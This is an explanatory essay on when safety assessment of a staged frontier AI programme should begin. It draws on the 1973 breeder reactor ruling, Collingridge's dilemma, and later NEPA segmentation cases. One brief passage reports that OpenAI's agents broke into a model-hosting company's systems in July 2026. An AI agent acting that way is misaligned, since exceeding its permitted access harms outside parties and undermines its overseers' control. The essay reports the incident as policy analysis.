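# When safety assessment of a staged AI development programme should begin

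## What is a staged AI programme, and why is it hard to time its assessment?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models in series. A company trains a model, sells access to it, and then uses the revenue, the data centres and, increasingly, the model itself to build a larger or better one. A staged programme is a planned series of this kind, in which each step prepares for or funds the next.

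Developers mostly assess the safety of AI one model at a time. A programme-level assessment would cover the likely effects of a whole series of models, and the alternatives to it, while some of the steps are still plans. This kind of assessment has a long history in the review of reactors and dams, where the main difficulty has also been timing. Reviewers who start early have little to examine, but by the time there is more to examine, people have already committed money, machines and their reputations to the plan.

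### From plan to successor

Developers start work on a model well before there is a model to test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning phase in which the developer allocates resources, decides how much computing power to use and runs preliminary experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments hear about full training runs in advance, pointing out that these runs are so expensive and long that companies plan and check them at length beforehand.

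In the preliminary experiments, developers train small, cheap models to test parts of the intended design. They compare the results, keep what works, and use scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to computing power, data and size) to estimate how the full-size model will perform. Pre-training follows. It is the first and usually the largest phase of the main training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The next phase is reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewards it for completing them well.

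OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September post on how the company's researchers use its AI, describes the same work as less orderly. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

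Before release, or instead of it, comes internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff or systems use the model. Outsiders know much less about how companies decide on this than about how they decide on public releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which cites researchers who suspect that internal rules for the decision may be largely absent. The gap matters more for a series than for any single model, because the internal users include the people who are building the successor. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI reported, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor.)

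Release can also be gradual. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that a developer widen a model's exposure to the outside world only as evidence of its safety builds up. The next model may follow soon after. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, and its staff's accounts of the two show how one stage can contribute to the next. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra and said models had only helped to carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said that his main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested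 a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These recollections from inside one company are weak evidence of how much the models contributed, but they establish that the product of one stage had become a tool for making the next.

### One model, or the series

A model-level assessment is meant to determine whether a particular model is safe to train, use or release. Shevlane and colleagues divide it into two stages. Before a large run, a developer can study weaker models from earlier runs or the trial runs, try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do, and use that forecast in a training risk assessment. Once the model exists, the developer can test it directly and use the results in a deployment risk assessment.

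A forecast can be made early enough to change the plan, but it relies on evidence about other, weaker models, while a test examines the model itself only after the developer has paid to train it. Campos and colleagues want developers to use both, because they think developers can use scaling laws to predict which danger levels a training run will probably cross, but can confirm this only by measuring during training. Current policies can rely heavily on late testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one company's statement that it typically repeats evaluations "as a frontier AI nears or completes training". The reviewers gave that policy 0% for evaluation frequency because it names no interval in computing power or time.

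A programme-level assessment has to forecast further ahead, to models whose design is not yet settled. One reason to attempt it, even though each model will get its own tests, is that some effects do not belong to any one model. Shevlane and colleagues exclude "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, from their scheme because testing a model reveals less about them. Another reason is that model testing comes too late to consider some alternatives. By the time a model is ready for testing, the remaining choices are to release it, restrict it or hold it back. It is too late for the company to pursue a different line of research for that model, though perhaps not for the model after next.

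The unit of assessment also affects what a safety restriction appears to achieve. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its unreleased model Astra to more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in the company's safety policy. According to figures OpenAI published, the computing hardware allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so the total for the RL work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers switching to models that the new rules did not cover.

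This evidence covers one company, one week and one kind of workload. Moving computing power to a less dangerous model may also be what a good safety rule should achieve. Still, an assessor looking only at Astra would have seen the work shrink by more than half, even though work across the programme continued at nearly the same volume.

Model-level testing is still necessary, because a programme-level review cannot find a specific flaw in a system that does not exist yet, and its forecasts may be badly wrong. The argument for a programme-level review is that reviewers can assess the programme's direction and total effect at a time when their findings could still change the plan. The question of whether such a time exists is much older than AI.

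### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early in a technology's life, while people can still control it, they know too little about the harm it may do to justify restricting it. Once the harm is plain to see, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

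Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the leaded petrol. Decades later everyone knew the harms, but change had become very hard. Collingridge called the difficulty of foreseeing harms the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the difficulty of making changes later the control horn. He attributed the control horn to entrenchment, which occurs because other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too. He also thought that some technologies are harder to correct from the outset, and his warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

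Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, then undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling think that later writers have taken up the dilemma but neglected much of the rest of his work. They warn that discussions of responsible innovation can end up focusing more on how to carry out the path already chosen than on which path to choose.

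Croy raises a good objection to Collingridge that applies directly to programmes built in stages. Flexibility costs money, and if prediction really is impossible at the start, nobody can say how much flexibility is worth buying, or whether the coming mistakes will be serious enough to justify it. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees. Nobody could foresee all the consequences of the car in 1908, when it was new, or of the electric car in 1990, but by 1990 forecasters had eighty years of motoring to go on.

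A later model in a series looks more like the electric car, because its makers have the record of its predecessors, including how people misused them and which safeguards failed. An assessor who starts at the second or third stage therefore has evidence to work from. The comparison weakens when a stage is meant to do something no earlier stage did, which is often the stage people most want assessed.

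History also suggests that the dilemma is less disabling than its starkest version implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety risk management, finds that regulators coped well with many new technologies because the harms arose through familiar mechanisms, such as the emission of a known pollutant. Less was known about the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power, but control was strong, with a limited number of facilities or standard designs, competent operators, layers of backup, and wide agreement that the risks needed strict control. The hard cases were technologies that caused harm by a newly discovered mechanism, those whose harm depended mostly on how people responded to them, and those too diffuse to define. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

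That verdict covers AI as a whole and predates today's large language models. Frontier training on its own somewhat resembles a reactor, with few operators and large, conspicuous machinery, although the uses of the finished models are as diffuse as the article warns. A review of the training programme might therefore achieve control more easily than a review of everything that people do with AI. But the same article argues that formal technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely guided collective decisions in advance, and have tended to drift towards easier questions or become mere procedure. Starting a review early would not prevent these problems.

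Collingridge was also not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) remark in a note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. This vagueness is hard to avoid for a technology that spreads gradually. A staged programme is easier to date because it has budgets, training runs and sometimes public targets.

### OpenAI's two announced stages

OpenAI has published such targets. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI capable of intern-level research by September 2026 and of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information.

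OpenAI announced in a post on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. It defines an automated "research intern" as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. In the same post, it reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months, so people supervise the system closely. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended.

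The second stage, which OpenAI still plans for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. The company describes it as a system that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Its stated purpose is to enable "iterative improvements", so it would help to produce further stages. OpenAI expects benefits from this because the system could also work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI.

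Much about the later stage is still open. The September post gives a task length for the "intern" but not for the "researcher", and it names no test for deciding when the researcher has been achieved. It does not say how many models will come in between or how much computing power they will take. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and the post does not settle how far they would continue to do so once the researcher exists.

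The largest unknown is the furthest stage, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach that stage safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace with capability. It says that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choice. In the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), the company adds that its reporting on the subject does not signal an intention to pursue full self-improvement.

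A public target binds a company less than a contract does, and OpenAI has shown that it will interrupt work. It paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors that a certain model will arrive on a certain date, so that they stay free to switch to a smaller or less risky one. A dated goal known across the industry may still make it harder for a company to change its plans, much as such a promise would.

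An assessor in late 2026 would therefore find a first stage already in daily use, a second stage due eighteen months later that has a name but no specification, and a developer that admits to an unsolved safety problem beyond it. The assessor would have to decide whether to assess the intern, the researcher and the models between them together or separately. If together, the assessor would also have to decide whether to start immediately, while so much of the second stage is unknown, or wait until there is more to examine. In 1973 a US appeals court had to answer the same two questions about a reactor programme that was years from commercial use, and it set out four factors for deciding when the review was due.

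## What test did the 1973 breeder reactor ruling set?

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write impact statements for legislative proposals and other "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". An impact statement is a detailed public document on the environmental effects of a proposed action and the alternatives to it. Most early lawsuits under the Act concerned single projects, such as a road or a dam. In 1971 the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific issues to the public, sued the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that developed nuclear power, to make it write a statement on its whole programme to develop a new kind of reactor.

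The Institute lost in the district court. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the trial judge, Hart (1972), saw "no certainty of any kind" that the reactor would ever be economically feasible, and thought the Commission owed no statement until it was about to build a demonstration plant. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him on 12 June 1973. Wright (1973), writing for the court in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, held that a research programme of this kind needs its own statement and, as a separate matter, that the statement for this programme was already due.

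### The reactor and the plan

A breeder reactor has a core surrounded by uranium-238, a common form of uranium that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons escaping from the core turn some of this uranium into plutonium, which reactors can use as fuel. At the time, a typical breeder was estimated to make enough plutonium in about ten years to refuel itself and fuel a second reactor of the same size.

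Breeder reactors were attractive because uranium-235, which ordinary reactors run on, seemed likely to run short. The Commission built several experimental breeders in the 1950s and by 1967 had made the version cooled by liquid sodium its largest civilian power project. In 1968 it published a ten-volume plan to develop the technology and create a self-sustaining industry that would sell it. President Nixon promised in June 1971 to complete a successful demonstration by 1980. Spending rose from $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 to $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the Commission expected to spend over $2 billion more, with private companies adding their own money.

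Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975) describes a programme planned in stages. A test reactor in Washington State would try out fuels and materials for a demonstration plant, the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee. A "near commercial" reactor would follow, and then electricity companies would build their own.

The Commission agreed that each test facility and demonstration plant needed an impact statement, and it had already written two. Its position on the programme as a whole was less consistent. It told the court that statements on individual plants would also cover the broader questions about the programme, but in the same brief it quoted its former chairman, James Schlesinger, calling it a "big mistake" to include such questions in a report about one facility. Elsewhere it conceded that a programme statement might be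 due some day.

### Why investment tends to compel use

Wright had two legal grounds for requiring a programme statement. The Commission asked Congress for breeder money every year, and he counted a budget request as a proposal for legislation. He also read "action" to include decisions that let others affect the environment, such as leasing public land to a private company. Developing the breeder counted because it would let electricity companies build reactors that nobody could build without the technology.

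His practical argument has had a more lasting influence. He reasoned that new technologies usually result from huge spending on research, which makes them capital investments. Once they are ready for the market, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". A review at that point would weigh the environmental costs against the benefits when the money already spent favoured going ahead.

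This need not be irrational. Suppose two energy technologies would each cost $2 billion to develop and then work equally well, but one is cleaner. Before the government spends anything, the cleaner one is the obvious choice. Once it has developed the dirtier one, switching would cost another $2 billion, so the cleaner technology has to be worth at least that much more. Keeping the dirtier one may now be the sensible decision, even though the facts about pollution haven't changed.

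In his notes, Wright gave a further reason for a public statement. He wrote that government development programmes create vested interests, and that an agency with a legal duty to promote a technology may play down its harms. A public statement would let people outside the agency judge the risks for themselves.

The same court had used similar reasoning in 1971, when it refused to let the Commission postpone its environmental review of a nuclear plant from the construction permit to the operating licence, because the plant would already be built by then. The breeder ruling extended this reasoning from building a plant to developing a technology. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), no court had previously considered whether the duty to conduct an environmental review applied to research and development. Later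 decisions narrowed the ruling.

### The "crystal ball" defence

The Commission's fallback argument was that a programme statement would be premature. It called the breeder "remote and speculative" and said that describing its effects would force the Commission "to look into the crystal ball", with results that would be "meaningless in terms of content".

Wright answered that the whole purpose of an impact statement is to predict effects before anyone acts, so "reasonable forecasting and speculation" were required. The Commission did not have to foresee the unforeseeable, or describe the breeders of the year 2000 as exactly as a highway agency might predict traffic on a new road. Where the effects were unknown, the Commission should say so in the statement, which it could amend as it learned more.

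The Commission was already preparing an "environmental survey" of the whole programme. Wright thought it was reluctant to call the survey an impact statement because it feared the courts would find it too thin. He told the Commission that the survey could satisfy the law if it made a good-faith effort to describe the programme's reasonably foreseeable effects, the alternatives and their effects, and the resources the programme would permanently use up. The Commission also had to prepare and circulate the document under the Act's procedures. Environmental Law Reporter thought the Commission's worry had some merit, since earlier rulings had been strict about detail. Wright was offering a looser standard of detail in return for an earlier start.

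### Four factors for choosing the moment

Wright called the timing "the most difficult question presented by this case". As Hart had put it at the hearing, everyone agreed that no statement was due at the stage of E = mc² and that one was due long before a thousand breeders were running. The question was when, between those two points, it became due.

This is the dilemma that Collingridge would describe seven years later. Wright wanted a statement late enough to rest on more than guesswork ("NEPA requires predictions, but not prophecy") and early enough to influence the decision. To find that point, he proposed weighing four considerations:

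- how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon;
- how much meaningful information already exists about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs;
- how far the programme is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options as it goes along;
- how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology does succeed.

Wright gave the factors no weights and set no threshold. The agency was to balance them first, because it had the expertise, and a court would then ask whether its decision had a rational basis. In this case, Wright relied largely on the Commission's own documents to find that it could have had no rational basis for its decision.

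Wright wrote that commercial use of the breeder was "far from speculative". He cited the sums Congress was appropriating, Nixon's 1980 deadline and the programme director's assurance that the plan could produce a competitive industry. The Commission had recently predicted that by 2000 the country's breeders would have as much generating capacity as all US power plants had in 1973. Wright remarked in a note that people in the field talked as if the question was "when" and no longer "if". He also thought ten years was not remote for an agency whose detailed schedule, in place since 1968, ran to 1980.

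The evidence on available information was the most awkward for the Commission. It had already published a cost-benefit analysis of the programme, with projections past the year 2000, and used it to persuade Congress to provide funding. *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs* (Golub, 1974) gives the analysis's forecast of how many breeders electricity companies would build: 49 in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s, 733 in the 2000s and 1,369 in the 2010s. The impact statement for the demonstration plant estimated how much radioactive waste one commercial-scale breeder would produce in a year and how much land would be needed to store it. Combining these estimates with the forecast would give totals for the programme. The Commission had left environmental costs out of its forecast, but Wright reasoned that if it could look far enough ahead to ask for money, it could also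 estimate the waste. It also had plenty of material on alternatives, including a study in progress that compared the risks and benefits of every major way of generating electricity through 2000.

As for commitments, the government was spending over $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that this had slowed work on other technologies, including other kinds of breeder. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) gives an example that Wright did not use. In 1972 Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed an eleven-year, $350 million programme on a breeder fuelled by molten salt. The officials whose approval it needed were already heavily committed to the sodium-cooled design. The Commission turned the proposal down, partly because it wanted fewer candidates and partly because the molten-salt reactor would breed less fuel. In January 1973 it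 told the laboratory to stop work.

Wright spent the least time on severity. The Commission expected the programme to have produced some 600,000 cubic feet (about 17,000 cubic metres) of concentrated high-level radioactive waste by 2000, which would stay dangerous for hundreds of years. He accepted that breeders might in many respects do less harm than coal or oil power plants, but said that a change in how the whole country made its electricity still called for "the most searching scrutiny".

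### Written reasons, and no order to stop

The procedural part of the ruling applies to programmes that are not yet ready for a statement. An agency running a long research programme should have a procedure, formal or informal, for considering at regular intervals, "perhaps annual", whether a statement is due. Whenever it decides to wait, it should write down why. Written reasons would show that the agency had considered the question and understood the legal standard, and would give a court something to review. The Commission had neither a procedure nor reasons on record, and Wright gave little weight to the explanations its lawyers produced afterwards.

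Hart's approach allowed an agency to put off an impact statement until the demonstration plant, while Wright's would require it to justify the delay every year or so with evidence that outsiders could check. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that agencies might come to find it easier to write the statement than to justify not writing one.

The appeals court granted a modest remedy, sending the case back for a declaration that a statement was due. The Institute had not asked for an injunction to halt the programme in the meantime, and Wright expressed no view on whether a court should grant one. It did ask the court to order the Commission, once it had a statement, to follow the course that best fitted the Act's policies. Wright doubted that a court could ever order that, and refused to do so here. He also said he was not questioning the wisdom of the breeder programme or the Commission's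 concern for public safety. The ruling gave outsiders a document they could dispute, but did not change who would decide about the reactor.

### The statement the Commission wrote

The Commission issued a draft environmental statement in 1974 and a proposed final version that December. Congress split the agency in two, and the half that took over the breeder programme, the Energy Research and Development Administration, incorporated the proposed version in its *Final environmental statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*.

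According to a 1975 note in Environmental Law Reporter, critics inside and outside government thought the document was poor. The Commission had again found that the benefits outweighed the costs. The Environmental Protection Agency, the General Accounting Office (which audits federal spending for Congress), the Rand Corporation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawyer had argued the Institute's case, all concluded that this finding relied on assumptions that favoured the breeder. The Commission assumed that electricity demand would grow by an average of 6.2 percent a year until 2020, while the Environmental Protection Agency expected demand in 2020 to be 28 to 33 percent lower than that growth would produce. The Commission also assumed that by 2000 a breeder would cost no more to build than an ordinary reactor. Rand calculated that even if costs fell by a tenth with every doubling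 of the number built, breeders would remain more expensive than ordinary reactors until at least 2020.

The Commission's successor was more cautious. It dropped the target of 400 breeders by 2000 and estimated between zero and 80. It also began to treat the demonstration plant and commercial use as separate decisions, and said building the first would not lead "inexorably or irresistibly" to the second. The General Accounting Office thought a firm decision on commercial use could wait seven to ten years.

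It is hard to say how much of this the ruling caused. The statement made the programme's assumptions public, and other agencies strongly criticised them within months. But the new agency had other reasons to distance itself from the old one, and neither the criticism nor the lower forecast slowed the spending. Cochran and colleagues cite an official figure of $481 million for the breeder programme in fiscal 1975. That year both houses of Congress voted by about two to one against halting construction money for Clinch River. Opponents in the debate applied Wright's argument to a single plant, warning that each year's investment would make the programme harder to stop.

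### How Clinch River ended

In September 1972 the Commission estimated that the plant would cost $699 million. Two years later the estimate was $1.7 billion. By September 1983 the government and its partners had spent about that much, and the estimate had passed $4 billion.

The first political dispute was about weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium it had separated with American help. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of plutonium and suspended the licensing of Clinch River. In a statement kept by The American Presidency Project, he called the plant "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" and complained that the government still had to spend $15 million a month on it. Congress kept funding the project, which bought components and stored them. President Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981. By the end of 1982 the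 design was mostly complete, and most of the components were in storage or on order.

The Senate ended the project on Wednesday 26 October 1983, when it voted 56 to 40 for Senator Gordon Humphrey's motion to drop a $1.5 billion appropriation to finish the plant, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*. The House had also provided no money for that year. Cochran and colleagues give the date as 23 October, but that was a Sunday, and the Congressional Record (1983) shows senators still debating the money on the 26th. On 15 December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the old agency's other successor, ended the licensing process.

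Cochran and colleagues attribute the end mainly to fears about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a growing belief that breeders would not be needed, or able to compete, for decades. They give safety a smaller part. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, gives a more political account, in which conservative groups turned against the plant and a budget office report showed that a last-minute plan for private financing would raise its cost. He adds, citing one unnamed Senate aide, that a film of concrete exploding on contact with molten sodium had alarmed some of the plant's supporters. Neither Sokolski nor Cochran and colleagues credit the impact statement. Both accounts come from opponents, as Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and Sokolski for Humphrey. But even *The Wall Street Journal* agreed with them on the economics, writing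 in 1983 that cheap uranium would keep breeders uneconomical until well into the next century.

### A wrong forecast inside the test

Breeder reactors never came into commercial use in the United States. *Status of U.S. Fast Reactor Development*, by Feng and Grabaskas, describes a government still working with companies towards first-of-a-kind demonstrations of fast reactors, the family that includes breeders. Hart was right on the narrow point that success was not certain.

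Wright was wrong to infer from the sponsors' confidence and heavy spending that the breeder would probably succeed. He knew that an agency might understate the risks of its own technology, but he did not apply the same suspicion to its sales forecasts. In 1974 the Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity for 2008, but the actual figure was about 100. However, Wright had to decide only whether the Commission could reasonably call the breeder too speculative to assess. It could not do so while telling Congress the opposite, whatever happened later. The question about commercial prospects can therefore be used to check whether a developer tells its reviewers the same thing as its funders, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the technology will work.

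The error also affected the evidence on information. The estimate of waste from one reactor may have been sound, but the programme total depended on the number of reactors, which the Commission was guessing. A better statement would have given a range that started near zero, as the successor agency did two years later.

The statement was probably still due in 1973, even though the forecast was wrong. The commitments and the harm to rival technologies were real whether or not the breeder succeeded. A programme heading for failure arguably has the greatest need for an early look at the alternatives, since the money spent on it buys nothing. The reviewers identified the weak economics in 1975, eight years before the Senate acted on them.

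The history gives less support to the strong claim that investment compels use, although Clinch River is not strictly a test of it, because Wright was writing about technologies that had reached commercial feasibility and the breeder never did. Past spending clearly had some influence, and may help to explain how the project survived a president who opposed it. In the 1983 debate Humphrey read out a memorandum from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, which claimed that supporters, when pressed, fell back on the $1.5 billion that taxpayers had already spent. The memorandum said the public should "cut its losses", and the Senate did. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* put the cost of closing the project at $175 million or more. Heavy commitment therefore made the programme slow and expensive to stop, but not impossible.

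Wright did not say what an agency should do when the four considerations conflict, because he found that all four pointed towards an immediate statement. They could conflict when, for example, the commitments are large and the possible harm is severe but little is yet known about the effects.

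## When do successive steps count as one programme?

In the breeder case, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that it was running a programme, so Wright only had to decide whether the programme needed its own statement, and when. An AI developer could say that it has separate products, not a programme, and someone would have to settle that before deciding when assessment should begin. US courts spent much of the fourteen years after the breeder case on disputes of this kind, over coal mines, engineered bacteria and farm animals. European courts had similar disputes over quarries and railways.

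Little of this law binds AI companies. The US Act applies to federal agencies, and affects private parties only when they need something like a federal permit or grant. The European rules also concern the environment. But the judges had to explain what makes several steps one undertaking, and their reasoning is easier to apply to other fields than their orders.

### Coal mines without a regional plan

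In the early 1970s mining companies wanted the coal under the Northern Great Plains, a region that includes parts of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. The federal government owned or controlled 60 to 80 percent of that coal. The Department of the Interior, which leased it, wrote one environmental impact statement on its national leasing policy and others on particular mines. Six environmental groups sued to require a statement on the whole region.

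Wright, again writing for the appeals court in Washington, came close to agreeing with them. The department had run several regional studies, and he concluded that it was "contemplating" a regional programme. He then used his four factors from 1973 to ask whether work on a statement had to begin. He thought enough was known about the effects and that they were severe enough. But he couldn't tell whether the department would adopt a programme, and the department had stopped approving most projects while a study was under way. He therefore gave the department 30 days after the study's interim report to say what role it meant to play in the region.

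The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Lewis Powell, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that an environmental impact statement is due when an agency makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and that the National Environmental Policy Act "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". A court could not order a statement on something an agency was only considering. He also reasoned that, in practice, nobody could predict how much coal the companies would mine without a regional plan, so there was no defined action whose effects and alternatives a statement could describe.

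Powell treated the national leasing policy as one programme, calling it "a coherent plan of national scope", but he did not treat the mines that way. The trial court had found no evidence that the companies' projects were parts of a plan or otherwise interrelated. The environmental groups pointed out that the mines would all use similar methods, but Powell thought this insignificant. Approving one lease also did not commit the department to approving another. According to the government, the mines hardly affected one another's water, since there were only 30 active or proposed mines in 90,000 square miles and few were within 50 miles of the next.

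He made one exception, for proposals that are before an agency at the same time and whose effects on a region would add up or reinforce each other. The agency must consider these together. It decides which proposals to group, and a court may interfere only if that choice is arbitrary. The review leaves out projects that are only contemplated. The Supreme Court reasoned that when those projects become proposals, their own impact statements will treat the earlier projects as part of the existing environment.

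That reasoning suits mines that happen to be near each other, but it fits poorly with anything built in stages. A staged programme tends to produce one proposal at a time. Under Powell's rule, each review would take the earlier stages as given and leave out the later ones, so no review would cover the whole series.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting on this point with Justice William Brennan, objected that courts could now step in only when it was too late for a good remedy. He would have kept Wright's test for a narrow class of cases in which the agency was likely to act and the lack of a statement would do great harm. Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) criticised the ruling for letting an agency review whatever "haphazard group of proposals" companies had submitted. A regional plan might have first opened the land that was easiest to restore and put off the decision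 on fragile areas for several years, by which time other energy sources might have made mining there unnecessary. A review of a single mine could not consider that alternative, because it concerns the order in which the mines open.

According to the article, it is "far from clear" that the Supreme Court would have rejected the four factors in the breeder case, where the agency admitted having a programme. Powell cited the breeder ruling on another point without criticising it. On this reading, a court cannot use the factors to find a programme that an agency denies having, but they may still help decide when to review a programme the agency acknowledges. In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected another part of Wright's reasoning when it held that an agency's annual budget request is not a proposal for legislation that needs its own statement. That left his argument that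 developing a technology is itself a major federal action.

### Engineered bacteria and larger farm animals

Wright returned to new technology in the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had banned the outdoor release of genetically engineered organisms in 1976. Two years later it let its director make exceptions, and by June 1983 he had approved three experiments. Two never took place. In the third, University of California scientists planned to treat crops with bacteria they had altered to protect plants from frost. A trial judge blocked this experiment and all further approvals because he thought the NIH should already have prepared an environmental impact statement on the whole series.

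The appeals court kept the ban on the frost experiment, whose review had dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in a single sentence, but lifted the ban on the others. Wright explained that the 1978 change of policy had not committed the Institutes to approving anything, and that the Act requires a review "at the point of commitment". He also could not yet say that reviewing experiments one by one would hide anything important, provided that each review was much more rigorous than the first.

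Federal regulations at the time called for a single statement if actions were "connected" or "cumulative", or so similar that one statement was the best way to assess them. Wright added two questions from an earlier case. He asked whether a programme statement could still contribute to the basic planning, and whether the agency was unreasonably narrowing the review by dividing up the programme, a practice lawyers call segmentation.

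The earlier case shows what can happen when the answer to the planning question is no. In *National Wildlife Federation v. Appalachian Regional Commission* (1981), the same court considered a network of highways begun in the 1960s. The roads formed a single programme, and the court said the network would presumably need a programme statement if it were newly proposed. But the court did not require one, because construction was well past its early stage.

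Wright did not require a programme statement for engineered organisms, but he did require the Institutes to consider writing one and to explain their decision. They were about to receive "a stream of applications for approval of a new technology with unknown environmental consequences". Judge George MacKinnon disagreed with this requirement. He thought that genetic engineering was in its infancy and had too many possible uses for one document to cover, and that opponents of the technology would use the exercise to cause delay.

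The same campaigners lost more heavily in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (D.C. Circuit, 1987). They wanted a statement on the Department of Agriculture's research into animal productivity, which took up about a fifth of its main research service's budget. They complained that the department had chosen to pursue larger, faster-growing and more productive animals without examining where that choice would lead. They did not object to any particular experiment.

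The research included embryo transfer in beef cattle, the management of lambing, and viral genes in poultry. Outside institutions chose much of the work that the department supported with grants, and the grants covered on average only a fifth of a project's cost. The court held that these projects were too diverse and separate to be one course of action. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the court also ruled that research objectives are not proposals for action.

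Each facility in the Atomic Energy Commission's breeder programme was meant to supply knowledge for the next, and they all led towards one kind of power plant. The Department of Agriculture's animal research had a common direction, but a failed study of lambs would not have delayed the work on poultry. A company that trains one AI model partly to help design the next is closer to the breeder programme, while one that says only that it wants to build ever more capable AI resembles the animal research.

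### The rule for research programmes, and its removal

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the Act, turned Wright's idea into a regulation. Section 1502.4 of its rules required agencies to write statements on federal research programmes for new technologies that could significantly affect the environment. The statement had to be available before investment or commitment reached a stage likely to determine later development or restrict later alternatives. The rule kept Wright's third factor but did not require agencies to balance it against the others. An agency had to decide only whether it was about to lose its freedom to choose something else, not whether the technology would succeed commercially.

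The Council's regulations also defined actions as connected if one automatically triggered another that might need a statement, if one could not or would not go ahead unless another came before it or at the same time, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification.

In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a harder case for this definition, a pipeline upgrade that resembles a model series in some ways. A gas company carried out the upgrade as four projects in quick succession, each with its own customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviewed them separately. The court held that this was segmentation despite the separate customers, because the projects were physically, functionally and financially linked and together produced a single improved pipeline. The court also relied on the fact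 that the regulator had dealt with the projects at overlapping times, so the case does not resolve the difficulty that *Kleppe* creates for steps proposed years apart.

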